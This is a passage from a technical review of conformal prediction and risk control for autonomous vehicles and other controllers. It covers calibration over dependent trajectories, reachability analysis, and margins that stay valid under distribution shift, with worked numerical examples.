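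As with coverage, requiring confidence widens the margin. With 199 cases, a 0-or-1 loss and a limit of 0.02, the average guarantee allows three misses in the calibration set, while a guarantee with 95% confidence allows none. For the accident costing 1,000 units and the limit of 0.5, the minimum number of calibration cases rises from 1,999 to 5,990, even when every calibration loss is zero. In Angelopoulos's experiments, Learn Then Test with 90% confidence was generally more conservative than conformal risk control, with or without the stability correction.

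### Rare catastrophes behind an acceptable average

Even a guarantee that holds with high confidence limits only the average cost. A limit of 0.5 units per approach permits a half-unit jolt in every approach or a 1,000-unit crash once in 2,000 approaches. A crash that rare has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,999 calibration cases. The guarantee still holds, because it counts the new case at full cost, but the team could easily mistake a calibration set without crashes for evidence that the crash can't happen.

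One response is to limit a risk measure that gives more weight to the worst outcomes. The best known is conditional value at risk, which at the 90% level is the average loss over the worst tenth of cases. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) limits this and related measures with a stated confidence. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* does so on average, for a simulated vehicle that plans around obstacles.

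In 1,000 runs with an oncoming obstacle, the vehicle avoided it every time with the calibrated margin and 67.5% of the time with an uncalibrated planner that limited the same measure. Most of the difference probably comes from calibration rather than the tail measure, because the researchers had shifted the predicted obstacle positions by half a metre in each direction and only the calibrated planner had data that revealed the shift. They did not test a margin calibrated to the ordinary average. The method weights each loss by its estimated place in the loss distribution, so its guarantee depends on how good that estimate is.

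The worst tenth is much too broad for rare crashes. If at most one approach in ten has a cost, the average over the worst tenth is ten times the overall average. A 1,000-unit crash once in 10,000 approaches and a one-unit bump once in ten both give a value of 1. To tell them apart, the designer must average over a much smaller fraction of the worst approaches or limit the probability of the severe crash directly. A direct limit of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 cases for the average guarantee and about 30,000 for 95% confidence.

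## Calibrating on trajectories whose steps depend on each other

A margin with a 5% miss rate covers one prediction at a time, but a car estimates the gap many times during one approach. Suppose an approach has 50 steps and the estimate misses 5% of the time at each of them. An approach then contains 2.5 misses on average, but the share of approaches with at least one miss depends on how the misses cluster:

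- If the steps were independent, the share would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.
- If a dirty lens caused a miss at every step of one approach in 20, and the other approaches had none, the share would be 5%.
- If every approach had two or three misses, it would be 100%.

A network that overestimates the gap in one frame will probably do so in the next, so the real share is probably below 92%. But the per-step guarantee allows any share from 5% to 100%.

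Clustering affects the calibration set too. Twenty approaches of 50 steps give 1,000 errors, but if a dirty lens spoils one approach in 20, there is a 36% chance that all 1,000 come from approaches with a clean lens.

### Many separate trajectories

A trajectory is the record of one run from start to finish. If a team records many runs independently, whole trajectories are exchangeable even though the steps within each one are not. The table compares three ways of using the trajectories, for 50 steps and α = 0.05.

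| Method | What the 95% guarantee covers | Minimum number of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Sample one random step from each trajectory | One random step of a new trajectory | 19 |
| Divide α among the steps | Every step of a new trajectory | 999 |
| Score each trajectory by its worst normalised error | Every step of a new trajectory | 19 |

Tabbara and colleagues sampled one state from each run. This is a sound way to measure how often the estimate is wrong, but it gives no useful limit on the chance of at least one miss during a trip.

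Dividing α equally among the 50 steps, as Strawn and colleagues did, gives each step its own margin with a miss rate of 0.05/50, or 0.1%. However the steps depend on each other, the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of these rates, 50 × 0.1% = 5%. If the steps were independent, the true chance would be 4.9%, so the margins would be only slightly wider than necessary. But if the misses all fell in the same few approaches, the chance could be as low as 0.1%, and the margins would be much wider than they need to be.

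The worst-step score avoids the division. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, reduce each trajectory to

s = max(w₁e₁, w₂e₂, …, w_T e_T),

where e_t is the error at step t and w_t is a positive weight. They then apply split conformal prediction to these scores. If a new trajectory's score is at most the calibrated value q, every one of its errors is at most q/w_t, so q/w_t is the margin for step t. They measure errors as distances, but the argument also holds if e_t counts only overestimates.

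The weights matter because errors are larger at some steps than others. Suppose the network typically overestimates the gap by 2 m at the start of an approach, when the obstacle is far away, and by 0.2 m at the end. With equal weights, the early errors determine q, and the car may have to allow 5 m at every step, including the last, when it is trying to stop 1 to 3 m short of the obstacle. Dividing each error by its typical size gives weights of 0.5 and 5. If q is then 2.5, the margin is 5 m at the start and 0.5 m at the end.

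Forecasts usually show the reverse pattern, since their errors grow the further ahead they predict. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) points out that summing squared errors has the same defect as equal weights, because later steps tend to dominate the sum.

### Choosing the weights

The guarantee holds for any positive weights that the designer fixes before looking at the calibration trajectories. Cleaveland and colleagues set aside some trajectories to choose the weights, and find those that minimise the 95% quantile of these trajectories' scores. They require the weights to add up to 1, since otherwise setting them all to zero would give the smallest quantile.

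With this constraint, q is the harmonic mean of the margins divided by the number of steps. A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest terms, so the optimisation favours tight margins where the predictor is accurate. That suits a braking car, which needs its tightest margins just before it stops. A planner that gets stuck because its margins are too wide several seconds ahead might do better with other weights.

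The optimisation makes the scores of the trajectories it uses smaller than the score of a new trajectory, so Cleaveland and colleagues compute q from a second set of trajectories.

They compared the method with dividing α in two simulations, each repeated 100 times with a 95% coverage target. In the first, a neural network predicted pedestrians' positions at 20 steps over 2.5 seconds. The worst-step score covered whole trajectories 95.6% of the time, compared with 99.5% for dividing α. In the second, a network predicted the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet at 25 steps, and coverage was 95.3% with the worst-step score and 99.3% with dividing α. The worst-step regions were smaller in both simulations, especially for the pedestrians, where the distribution of prediction errors had a longer tail.

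Some of the difference for the pedestrians comes from the small sample. Dividing 5% across 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step, and with 646 calibration trajectories, the rule sets the margin at each step to the largest error at that step. The worst-step method could ignore about 5% of trajectories.

Choosing the weights for the pedestrians required only 50 trajectories. For the jet, using 400 trajectories instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller but left fewer for computing q, and the standard deviation of the coverage rose from about 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

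### Planning among pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses margins calculated by dividing α across time steps in a model predictive controller. At each step, a neural network predicts where nearby pedestrians will walk, and the controller plans a path that stays outside a circle around each predicted position.

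Although the controller plans several steps ahead, its safety proof uses only the margins for one step ahead. When the car takes an action, its next position is safe if the prediction for that moment is within its margin, and the car makes a new plan before it has to act again. The proof therefore requires every one-step prediction in a run to be within its margin. Dividing α ensures this with probability 95%. The margins for later steps help the car avoid positions from which no safe plan exists, but the proof assumes that the planner always finds a solution.

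In their first experiment, Lindemann and colleagues simulated a robot moving among three pedestrians for 20 steps. They used 2,000 trajectories for calibration and 500 for testing. The target coverage was 95%, and the regions predicted at the start covered the pedestrians at every step in 498 of the 500 test trajectories (99.6%). Replanning at each step produced better paths than following the initial plan to the end, reducing the average value of the objective, which penalised speed, from 414 to 367.

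The second experiment simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the CARLA simulator and used 1,500 calibration trajectories. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 test runs. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of one or fewer violations would be less than 4%.

The formal guarantee for those runs was weaker than 95%. Each run had 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the 5% by only 30 because calibration trajectories were scarce. The chance of a missed prediction somewhere in a run could therefore be as high as 10%. They also used the smallest of the margins computed at different times, and added slack to the constraint because the car didn't move exactly as their model predicted. The theorem doesn't cover these changes, though they may have been harmless.

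### One long trajectory

Some controllers produce one long record instead of thousands of separate runs. An insulin pump, for example, produces one for each patient. Neighbouring readings are closely related, but today's errors may have little to do with those of a month ago. Mixing describes how fast this dependence fades over time.

*Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) studies Markov chains, in which the next state depends on the past only through the present state. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which the probability of any event is within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. After k mixing times, the difference is at most 1/2ᵏ. For processes that are not Markov chains, a common condition is β-mixing, which requires the dependence between the process up to now and the process more than *n* steps ahead to shrink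 to zero as *n* grows.

They prove that if a team applies the ordinary procedure to n consecutive steps of a Markov chain, the loss of coverage is at most of order

√(t_mix ln n / n).

With a mixing time of 50 steps and 10,000 calibration steps, the main term is √(50 × 9.21/10,000), or about 0.21, ignoring constants. The exact bound is u + exp(−2nu²/(9 t_mix)) for a chain that starts in its long-run distribution and is independent of the training data. The best choice of u gives 0.31, so a margin with a 95% target would have a guaranteed coverage of only 64%. Reducing the main term to 0.01 would take about eight million steps.

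The actual loss is usually much smaller. In *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) prove that the ordinary procedure works with a small penalty on data that are stationary (the probabilities don't change over time) and β-mixing. The effect of dependence was also small in their experiments. Their proof replaces exchangeability with two conditions: the share of calibration errors below a threshold must be close to its long-run value, and a new case must behave almost as if it were independent of the training data. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) studies why the ordinary procedure does so well on such data.

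Part of the reason may be that dependence mainly affects the spread of the coverage, not its average. In a stationary process, every step has the same error distribution, so no threshold looks systematically better in the calibration record than it is. But dependent steps provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If 50 steps are worth about one independent case, 10,000 steps are worth about 200, and the standard deviation of the coverage is about 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.2. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive a central limit theorem for the coverage that a margin achieves on test data, which an engineer can use to judge whether low coverage in a test is more than chance. They also show that when dependence fades very slowly, the coverage may not follow a bell curve even in large samples.

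### Thinning and blocking

A simple remedy is thinning, which keeps only one step in every K. Zheng and Proutiere prove that a good choice of K reduces the coverage loss to order t_mix/(n ln n), or about 0.0005 in the example, with little effect on the margin.

These results are for large samples, and 10,000 steps is not a large sample when the mixing time is 50. Keeping one step in 500 leaves 20 cases, spaced ten mixing times apart. Once the process has settled, treating these cases and a new one 500 steps after the last as independent changes any probability by at most 20/2¹⁰, or about 2%. The guaranteed coverage is then 20/21 − 0.02, or about 93%, far better than 64%. By the same argument, limiting the loss of coverage to 0.0005 would require gaps of about 750 steps, which would leave 13 cases, too few for a finite margin at a 5% target.

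Another drawback of thinning is that coverage can vary a lot around its average, and the guarantee covers only the average. After thinning, the margin is the largest of only 20 errors, so its coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. Using all 10,000 steps probably gives a more reliable margin in practice, even though the proven guarantee is much worse.

Blocking makes it possible to use every step and do the thinning only in the proof. Lee and Matni (2024), in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, divide a record of T steps into interleaved subsequences, each made up of every a-th step. Each subsequence has m = T/a widely spaced cases that behave almost like independent ones. For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss exceeds its limit by at most

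γ = √(ln(a/(δ − Tβ(a)))/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where β(a) measures the dependence that remains after a steps.

If the dependence halves every 50 steps and δ is 0.05, even the best spacing gives a γ of about 1 for 10,000 steps, so the bound is useless. For a million steps, γ is 0.12.

Lee and Matni's main advance is to drop the requirement of strict stationarity, which they consider too strong for control. A system that starts from rest isn't stationary, because its possible states spread out over time. Their theorem only requires the system to approach a long-run distribution, as a stable linear system with random disturbances does. They also treat systems that keep drifting, but the extra error may then persist however long the record is. A braking approach ends after a few seconds and has no long-run behaviour, so calibrating on separate trajectories suits it better.

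### Removing the dependence

Dai, Wu and Politis (2026) transform the data so that the dependence almost disappears, in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*. They estimate the distribution of the next value given the last few, and replace each observation with its rank, the estimated probability of a value that low or lower. A glucose reading of 180 mg/dL might have a rank of 0.5 if the previous reading was 178, but 0.99 if it was 120. If the estimated distribution were exact, the ranks would be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. They then apply conformal prediction to the ranks and convert the result back into an interval for the next value.

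The interval can depend on the current situation, and Dai and colleagues show that its coverage approaches the target for each recent history as the record grows. For finite records, they bound the error in the average coverage. The method assumes a strictly stationary process that settles quickly, and it predicts only one step ahead. It also needs each true value before it can predict the next. This is feasible with a glucose sensor, but a car has no access to the true gap while it is braking.

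Mixing may be a stronger condition than necessary. For example, suppose a process moves at each step from x to x/2 or to (x + 1)/2, depending on a coin toss. After 20 steps, the starting value changes the result by less than a millionth. But from a known start, the distribution after t steps covers only 2ᵗ values, while the long-run distribution covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. The difference in probability between the two distributions never shrinks, so the process doesn't mix. Zhai and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much the present value would change if one past disturbance were different.

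### Bounding errors by region and following them through the dynamics

A designer who knows the equations of motion and the control law can use reachability analysis to check whether the car will stop in time, which margins on the individual estimates can't establish alone. The analysis computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in, given limits on the starting state and the estimation errors.

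Suppose a car starts its approach with a gap of 59 to 61 m, and its estimate of the gap can be off by at most 3 m. The controller may then brake as if the gap were anything from 56 to 64 m. The analysis calculates the set of all gaps and speeds that could result, and repeats this for each step. If no set includes a gap of zero, the car can't collide as long as every error stays within its limit. If the limits hold for a whole trajectory with probability 95%, the car avoids a collision with at least that probability.

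The sets can grow quickly, so tight limits are important. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, observe that perception errors often depend more on the system's state than on the time. Images blur at high speed, for example, whenever that happens. These researchers, from the University of Florida and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, calibrate a separate limit for each region of the state space:

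1. Divide the possible states into M regions, using one set of trajectories.
2. In a second set, record the largest error that each trajectory makes within each region.
3. Apply split conformal prediction to these errors in each region, with a miss rate of α/M.
4. Run the reachability analysis, using the limit for whichever region the state is in.

The method divides α among regions instead of steps. With seven regions and 90 steps, a 5% target needs at least 139 trajectories, while dividing by steps needs at least 1,799. Step 4 uses the true state, which the car can't observe while driving, so the car couldn't simply look up the limit for its region. An analysis before deployment can still use the limits because it considers all possible states.

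An evolutionary algorithm searches for good regions. It gives more weight to limits that apply early in a trajectory, because early errors have more time to grow, and to regions the system visits often. Waite and colleagues found that the placement of regions matters, since dividing the range evenly into five regions gave larger sets than dividing it into four.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to regions in several dimensions and allowed a different miss rate for each region. They tested it on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and they had 2,000 trajectories for choosing regions and calibrating. They compared the method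 with the worst-step score of Cleaveland and colleagues. The table gives the size of the computed sets over 90 steps, with equal miss rates for all regions.

| Error limits | Sum of set widths | Widest set | Test coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 0.203 | 95.3% | 100 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
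| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Worst-step score, best version | 5.508 | 0.177 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

Using seven regions reduced the total width by 21% but made the analysis take five times as long. When a set overlaps two regions, the analysis has to follow each possibility separately, and these branches multiply. The difference in test coverage could be due to chance.

The 95% is an average over all starting positions, but Waite and colleagues computed their set sizes only for the middle fifth of the starting positions in the calibration data. If the 5% of runs with a miss all started in that fifth, a quarter of the runs starting there would have a miss.

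The gain was much smaller for a one-tenth-scale racing car that used laser distance measurements to take a corner. The total area of the sets was 2.456 m² with nine regions and 2.469 m² with the worst-step score. The analysis guaranteed that the car would stay at least 21.0 cm from the walls, compared with 20.0 cm for the best worst-step version. Geng and colleagues limited the number of branches by merging similar ones into larger sets. Allowing 100 branches per step instead of 300 cut the computation time from 213 to 109 hours without reducing the guaranteed distance, but allowing only 25 reduced that distance to 9 cm.

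The racing car's controller always steered fully left or fully right, which caused most of the branching. This probably explains why better error limits helped so little.

When the equations are too complicated for this analysis, a cruder way to extend a one-step margin is to use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much one step can magnify the difference between two states. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares such a bound with separate margins for each step and with the largest error over five steps. The Lipschitz bound soon becomes useless over longer periods. If each step adds an error of at most q and multiplies the existing error by up to 1.2, the total can reach 7.4q after five steps and about 45,000q after 50.

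Calibration can also use errors in the controller's output instead of its perception. The University of Florida group says one can bound errors in either states or actions, for single steps or whole trajectories, and that the guarantee differs slightly in each case.

### Which conditions data can confirm

Records can show whether some of the conditions behind these guarantees hold. They show how many trajectories the team used, whether it chose the weights or regions on separate data, whether the same version of the controller produced every trajectory, and whether the planner ever failed to find a solution.

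Independence between trajectories is harder to establish. A team can check whether errors from the same day or the same car resemble each other and, if they do, keep only one approach from each group. But this check can't reveal a shared cause that was constant throughout data collection, such as a dry summer.

A short mixing time is harder still to confirm from a single record. Suppose a bump knocks the camera out of alignment once in 100,000 steps on average, and the camera stays misaligned until the next service. A record of 10,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no such bump. The errors in that record may seem to become independent of the past within 50 steps, although the full process takes far longer to mix. An argument for a short mixing time must therefore use knowledge of the system, for example that it checks the camera's alignment automatically before every trip.

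With reachability analysis, the guarantee also depends on the equations of motion. Track tests can measure how far a real car departs from them, but the racing car's equations hold only if its tyres don't slip, so the 95% guarantee doesn't cover a patch of ice.

Finally, Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car doesn't change how pedestrians walk. Recordings made without the car can't test this, because they don't show how pedestrians react to it.

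## Correcting for conditions that differ from the calibration data

A team that calibrates its margin on dry summer roads has no guarantee for a wet winter, even if it collected every approach independently. A new road surface or an ageing camera can cause the same problem, as can a different group of patients for an insulin pump. These are all distribution shifts from outside the controller. (A controller can also shift its own data by driving differently, which calls for other remedies.)

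Differences from the calibration data are hard to avoid. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) cite researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two standard image-recognition benchmarks using the original procedures. The accuracy of published models still fell by 3% to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other. Cauchois and colleagues also ran standard conformal prediction on nine datasets with a 95% coverage target, and reweighted the test data along the direction in which the inputs already varied most. Even small reweightings often pushed coverage below 95%, sometimes far below.

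### A shift that the total error hides

Suppose the network's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m in all weather. On average, it underestimates the gap by 0.4 m on dry roads and overestimates it by 0.4 m on wet roads. The two error distributions are mirror images, so the absolute errors have the same distribution. The team calibrates only on dry roads, with a 5% target.

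| | Dry roads | Wet roads |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.86 m | 0.86 m |
| All misses, two-sided margin of 2.11 m | 5% | 5% |
| Dangerous misses, two-sided margin of 2.11 m | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| Dangerous misses, one-sided margin of 1.24 m | 5% | 20% |

A team that tracked only the average error or the total miss rate would not notice that dangerous misses had risen sevenfold with one margin and fourfold with the other. Real shifts are rarely exact mirror images, but a team should still check the errors in each direction separately.

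### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, consider the case in which the inputs change but their relation to the truth does not. Wet-road images become more common, for example, but the distribution of true gaps for any given image stays the same. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, the density of input x in the new conditions divided by its density in the calibration conditions. Each calibration case then receives the share

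pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new case receives the remaining share, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The margin is the smallest score at which the shares of all scores up to that point add up to at least 1 − α.

The proof resembles the ranking argument. Suppose someone knows all n+1 cases but not which one is new. Under this kind of shift, each case's probability of being the new one is proportional to its value of w instead of equal for all, so the new score is a random draw from the n+1 scores with these probabilities.

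For example, suppose 50 of 500 calibration approaches were on wet roads, but 82% of approaches will be wet in use. Each wet case has a weight of 0.82/0.10 = 8.2, and each of the 450 dry cases has a weight of 0.18/0.90 = 0.2. The weights add up to 500, or 508.2 with a new wet case. With a 5% target, the cases above the margin can have a total weight of at most 25.4. The new case counts for 8.2 of this, which leaves 17.2, enough for two wet calibration errors and four dry ones to exceed the margin.

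Without weights, 24 errors could exceed the threshold. If all 24 came from wet roads, the car would miss in about half of its wet approaches, or roughly 39% of all approaches.

The price is that the margin now depends mostly on 50 cases. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which here is 500²/(450 × 0.04 + 50 × 67.24) = 250,000/3,380, or about 74. With 74 ordinary cases, coverage would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 500.

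The rule can be too optimistic when the heavily weighted cases also have the largest errors. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives a large-sample variance that depends on the weights of the cases beyond the margin. In the example, this formula gives 2.8 points if every miss occurs on a wet road.

If a new case has more than 5% of the total weight, the method visibly fails by giving an infinite margin. For example, if a condition made up 1% of the calibration data but 30% of approaches in use, a new case of that kind would have a weight of 30, which is more than 5% of the total.

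### How well weighting works

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using a quarter of them for calibration in each of 5,000 trials. They created a known shift by resampling the test data. With a 90% target, this shift reduced coverage without weights from 90.2% to 82.2%. Using the true weights raised it to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between trials, by about as much as expected from the effective sample size.

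The designer has to estimate the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. If it gives probability p that an input is new, the ratio is proportional to p/(1 − p). This requires images from wet roads but no measured gaps, which helps because measuring the gaps is the hard part. With estimated weights, coverage was 91.0% for both logistic regression and random forest classifiers.

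The experiment was favourable because it had only five input variables and logistic regression had exactly the right form for the shift. The random forest sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even so, the random forest's intervals were much longer in some trials. A classifier given whole camera images could probably distinguish winter from summer almost perfectly, which would make the weights useless. If only the amount of rain changes, and images taken in the same rain look the same as before, the designer can use the ratio for rain alone.

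Errors in the weights reduce coverage. Ai and Ren (2024) prove in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* that coverage falls by at most half the average absolute error in the ratio, once the estimated weights have been scaled to average 1. If 90% of approaches were wet instead of 82%, the guarantee in the example would fall from 95% to 87%.

A more basic limitation is that new images can't reveal a change in the relation between image and gap. Suppose a knock tilts the camera slightly, so that an image that used to correspond to a gap of 30 m now corresponds to 28 m. The images may look ordinary, and no weighting of old cases will correct the error. Cauchois and colleagues doubt that shifts in the inputs alone are more common in practice than other kinds of shift.

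### Margins for every distribution within a stated distance

A designer can use a robust margin without identifying the shift. The designer states how far the new distribution may be from the calibration distribution, and the margin must work for every distribution within that distance.

The simplest measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A miss is an event, so if the distance is at most 0.03,

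P(miss in new conditions) ≤ P(miss in calibration conditions) + 0.03 ≤ α + 0.03.

With a distance of 0.03, a 5% target could therefore become 8%. To keep the rate at 5%, the designer calibrates to 2%, which requires at least 49 cases instead of 19. But a target of one miss in a thousand could become 31 in a thousand, and no finite margin can bring the rate back down to the target. Once the distance reaches α, the worst case puts more probability beyond any finite margin than the target allows. A distance of 0.03 can arise when only 3% of approaches are in a kind of weather that the calibration data lacked.

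The designer can give more weight to calibration cases that are closer to current conditions. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives the full formula, in which each distance measures the effect of swapping one calibration case with the new one. Suppose this distance is 0.10 for each of 400 summer cases and 0.01 for each of 99 autumn cases. With equal weights, the loss is at most 8.2 percentage points. Giving each summer case a tenth of the weight of an autumn case reduces this bound to 3.6 points. The designer must fix the weights without looking at the data.

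*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses robust margins to check requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as "the altitude stays above 60 feet for the whole period". Each trajectory has a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and larger if it does so comfortably. The paper's most direct method uses the predicted robustness minus the true robustness as its score, so only overestimates of robustness, the dangerous errors, count.

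In a simplified F-16 example, they raised the standard deviation of the altitude noise from 3 feet to 3.5. The estimated distance was 0.142, so an 80% target required calibrating to about 94%. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached the target only with the robust margin.

They also simulated a robot arm that had to carry a box past a human inspector at moderate speed. Moving the box's starting area by 1 cm in each direction gave an estimated total variation distance of 0.051 between the score distributions. An 80% target was still achievable, but a 95% target would have required an infinite margin. Total variation is therefore a very coarse measure for strict targets, at least when the designer has to protect against the worst case.

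### Distances that allow tighter margins

Total variation belongs to a family called f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the likelihood ratio over the calibration distribution, with f(1) = 0. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the worst-case margin for an f-divergence is just an ordinary quantile at a stricter level, which depends on f, the permitted distance and α but not on the data. The chi-squared divergence, for example, uses f(t) = (t − 1)². If the calibration miss rate is m and the divergence is at most ρ, the new miss rate is at most

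m + √(ρm(1 − m)).

The added term shrinks along with m, so strict targets remain possible. With ρ = 0.01, guaranteeing at most one miss in a thousand requires calibrating to about one in 12,000, which takes about 12 times as much data as usual. However, using any finite ρ assumes that the new conditions include nothing that had zero probability in the calibration conditions, because the chi-squared divergence would then be infinite.

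The Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows for both small changes everywhere and a few arbitrary ones. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, let every score move by up to ε and a fraction ρ of the cases change in any way at all. A new score can exceed q only if the old one exceeded q − ε or the case is among the arbitrary ones. Hence

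P(new score > q) ≤ P(old score > q − ε) + ρ.

The designer calibrates to α − ρ and adds ε to the result. If rain can add up to 0.3 m to any overestimate (ε) and 1% of approaches are unpredictable (ρ), a 5% target (α) means calibrating to 4% and adding 0.3 m. With a one-sided score, ε only has to cover increases in the score, so rain that made the network underestimate the gap by 5 m would not require a larger ε.

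The next table compares the methods for a shift that adds exactly 0.3 m to every overestimate. It assumes normally distributed calibration errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m, a large calibration set, and a designer who knows the exact size of the shift.

| Method | Stated distance | Margin | Dangerous misses after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 1.64 m | 8.9% |
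| Total variation | 0.119 | Infinite | 0% |
| Chi-squared | 0.094 | 2.20 m | 2.9% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | ε = 0.3 m, ρ = 0 | 1.94 m | 5.0% |

The Lévy–Prokhorov margin does best here because it describes exactly this kind of shift. Weighting is much better for the earlier change from 10% to 82% wet roads. The total variation distance for that change is 0.72, so the total variation margin would be infinite, and a chi-squared margin would need at least 2,300 calibration cases.

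Ai and Ren combine the two approaches, using weights to correct for the change in inputs and a robust allowance for changes that can't be detected from the inputs. In the wet-road example, a total variation allowance of 0.02 for hidden changes would reduce the 5% to 3%. The margin would then have to be at least as large as the worst of the 50 wet-road errors.

### Experiments with robust margins

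Aolaritei and colleagues added noise to test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs), and changed 1% to 5% of the labels. With a 90% coverage target, standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew, while the chi-squared and Lévy–Prokhorov methods both maintained coverage. The two methods' prediction sets were about the same size on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST.

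The researchers tuned both methods to the shifts they were testing. They knew the share of changed labels, chose a factor linking ε to the noise because it worked well, and set the chi-squared distance separately for each shift. They also ran tests on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, a shift they had not created themselves. Suitable values of ε and ρ gave 90% coverage with about 7 of 182 possible labels per image, but finding those values required the true labels from the new locations.

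As with ordinary margins, a particular calibration set may be inadequate even when average coverage is good. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports image-corruption tests in which a Lévy–Prokhorov method averaged 90.7% coverage, but only 74.5% of the calibration draws reached the target.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, tested robust margins in a planner. A simulated car had to avoid two other road users in a two-lane corridor, in ten environments that differed in where the others were heading. The planner observed their sideways speed, and a generative model used it to produce synthetic prediction errors for calibration. With a 90% coverage target, a margin calibrated in a single fixed environment led to frequent safety violations when the car followed its first plan to the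 end. Calibrating on the synthetic errors alone still allowed some violations. Adding a robust allowance for the generative model's own errors gave almost perfect safety and the target coverage in all ten environments.

Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even where coverage was poor, so the safety results alone are weak evidence about the margins. Rahaman and colleagues don't report how wide the margins were. Four of the five environments missing from the generative model's training data lay between environments that were included, which makes them much easier to handle than a new kind of traffic. With enough synthetic samples, planning took up to half a second per step, while the simulated car moved in steps of an eighth of a second.

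### Who supplies the distance

Every method above needs a number that the calibration data can't provide. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without the two densities. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate plausible shifts, but describe it as heuristic. Zhao and colleagues estimated their distances from hundreds of trajectories recorded after the shift. This was reasonable for checking the theory, but a team with that much labelled data from the new conditions could calibrate on it instead.

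No calibration method can confirm that an error bound holds in conditions absent from the data, such as the heavy rain in Cai and Koutsoukos's simulation, where the estimate was off by almost 11 m. If the calibration set contained no such rain, weighting would have no cases to use, and the chi-squared divergence would be infinite. A Lévy–Prokhorov margin would cover the crash only if someone had allowed for an extra 10 m or so, or had counted heavy rain in the fraction of cases that may change arbitrarily and accepted a miss every time it occurred. Updating the margin during operation can help on later approaches, but not on the first one in the rain.

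Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to drone swarms in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, and acknowledge that the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is often not known exactly beforehand. They treat it as a parameter for adding robustness, as engineers do in robust control, a comparison Rahaman and colleagues also make. Stating a distance at least gives reviewers an explicit assumption to challenge, whereas using an ordinary conformal margin means assuming, without saying so, that the distance is zero.

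This reply is good, but it works better for some measures of distance between distributions than for others. In robust control, the uncertainty is often in a physical quantity that engineers can measure, such as a vehicle's mass. Few reviewers could say whether a total variation distance of 0.05 is realistic for a winter in Norway. They could more easily dispute a claim that rain adds at most 0.3 m to an overestimate in 99% of approaches, and a day of tests on a track might refute it.

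The team can also work backwards from the margin it plans to install. If it calibrated the margin to a 1% error rate and can tolerate 5%, the margin allows for a total variation distance of up to 0.04. People who know the roads then need to judge whether conditions will stay within that distance.

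## Recalibrating when the controller changes its own data

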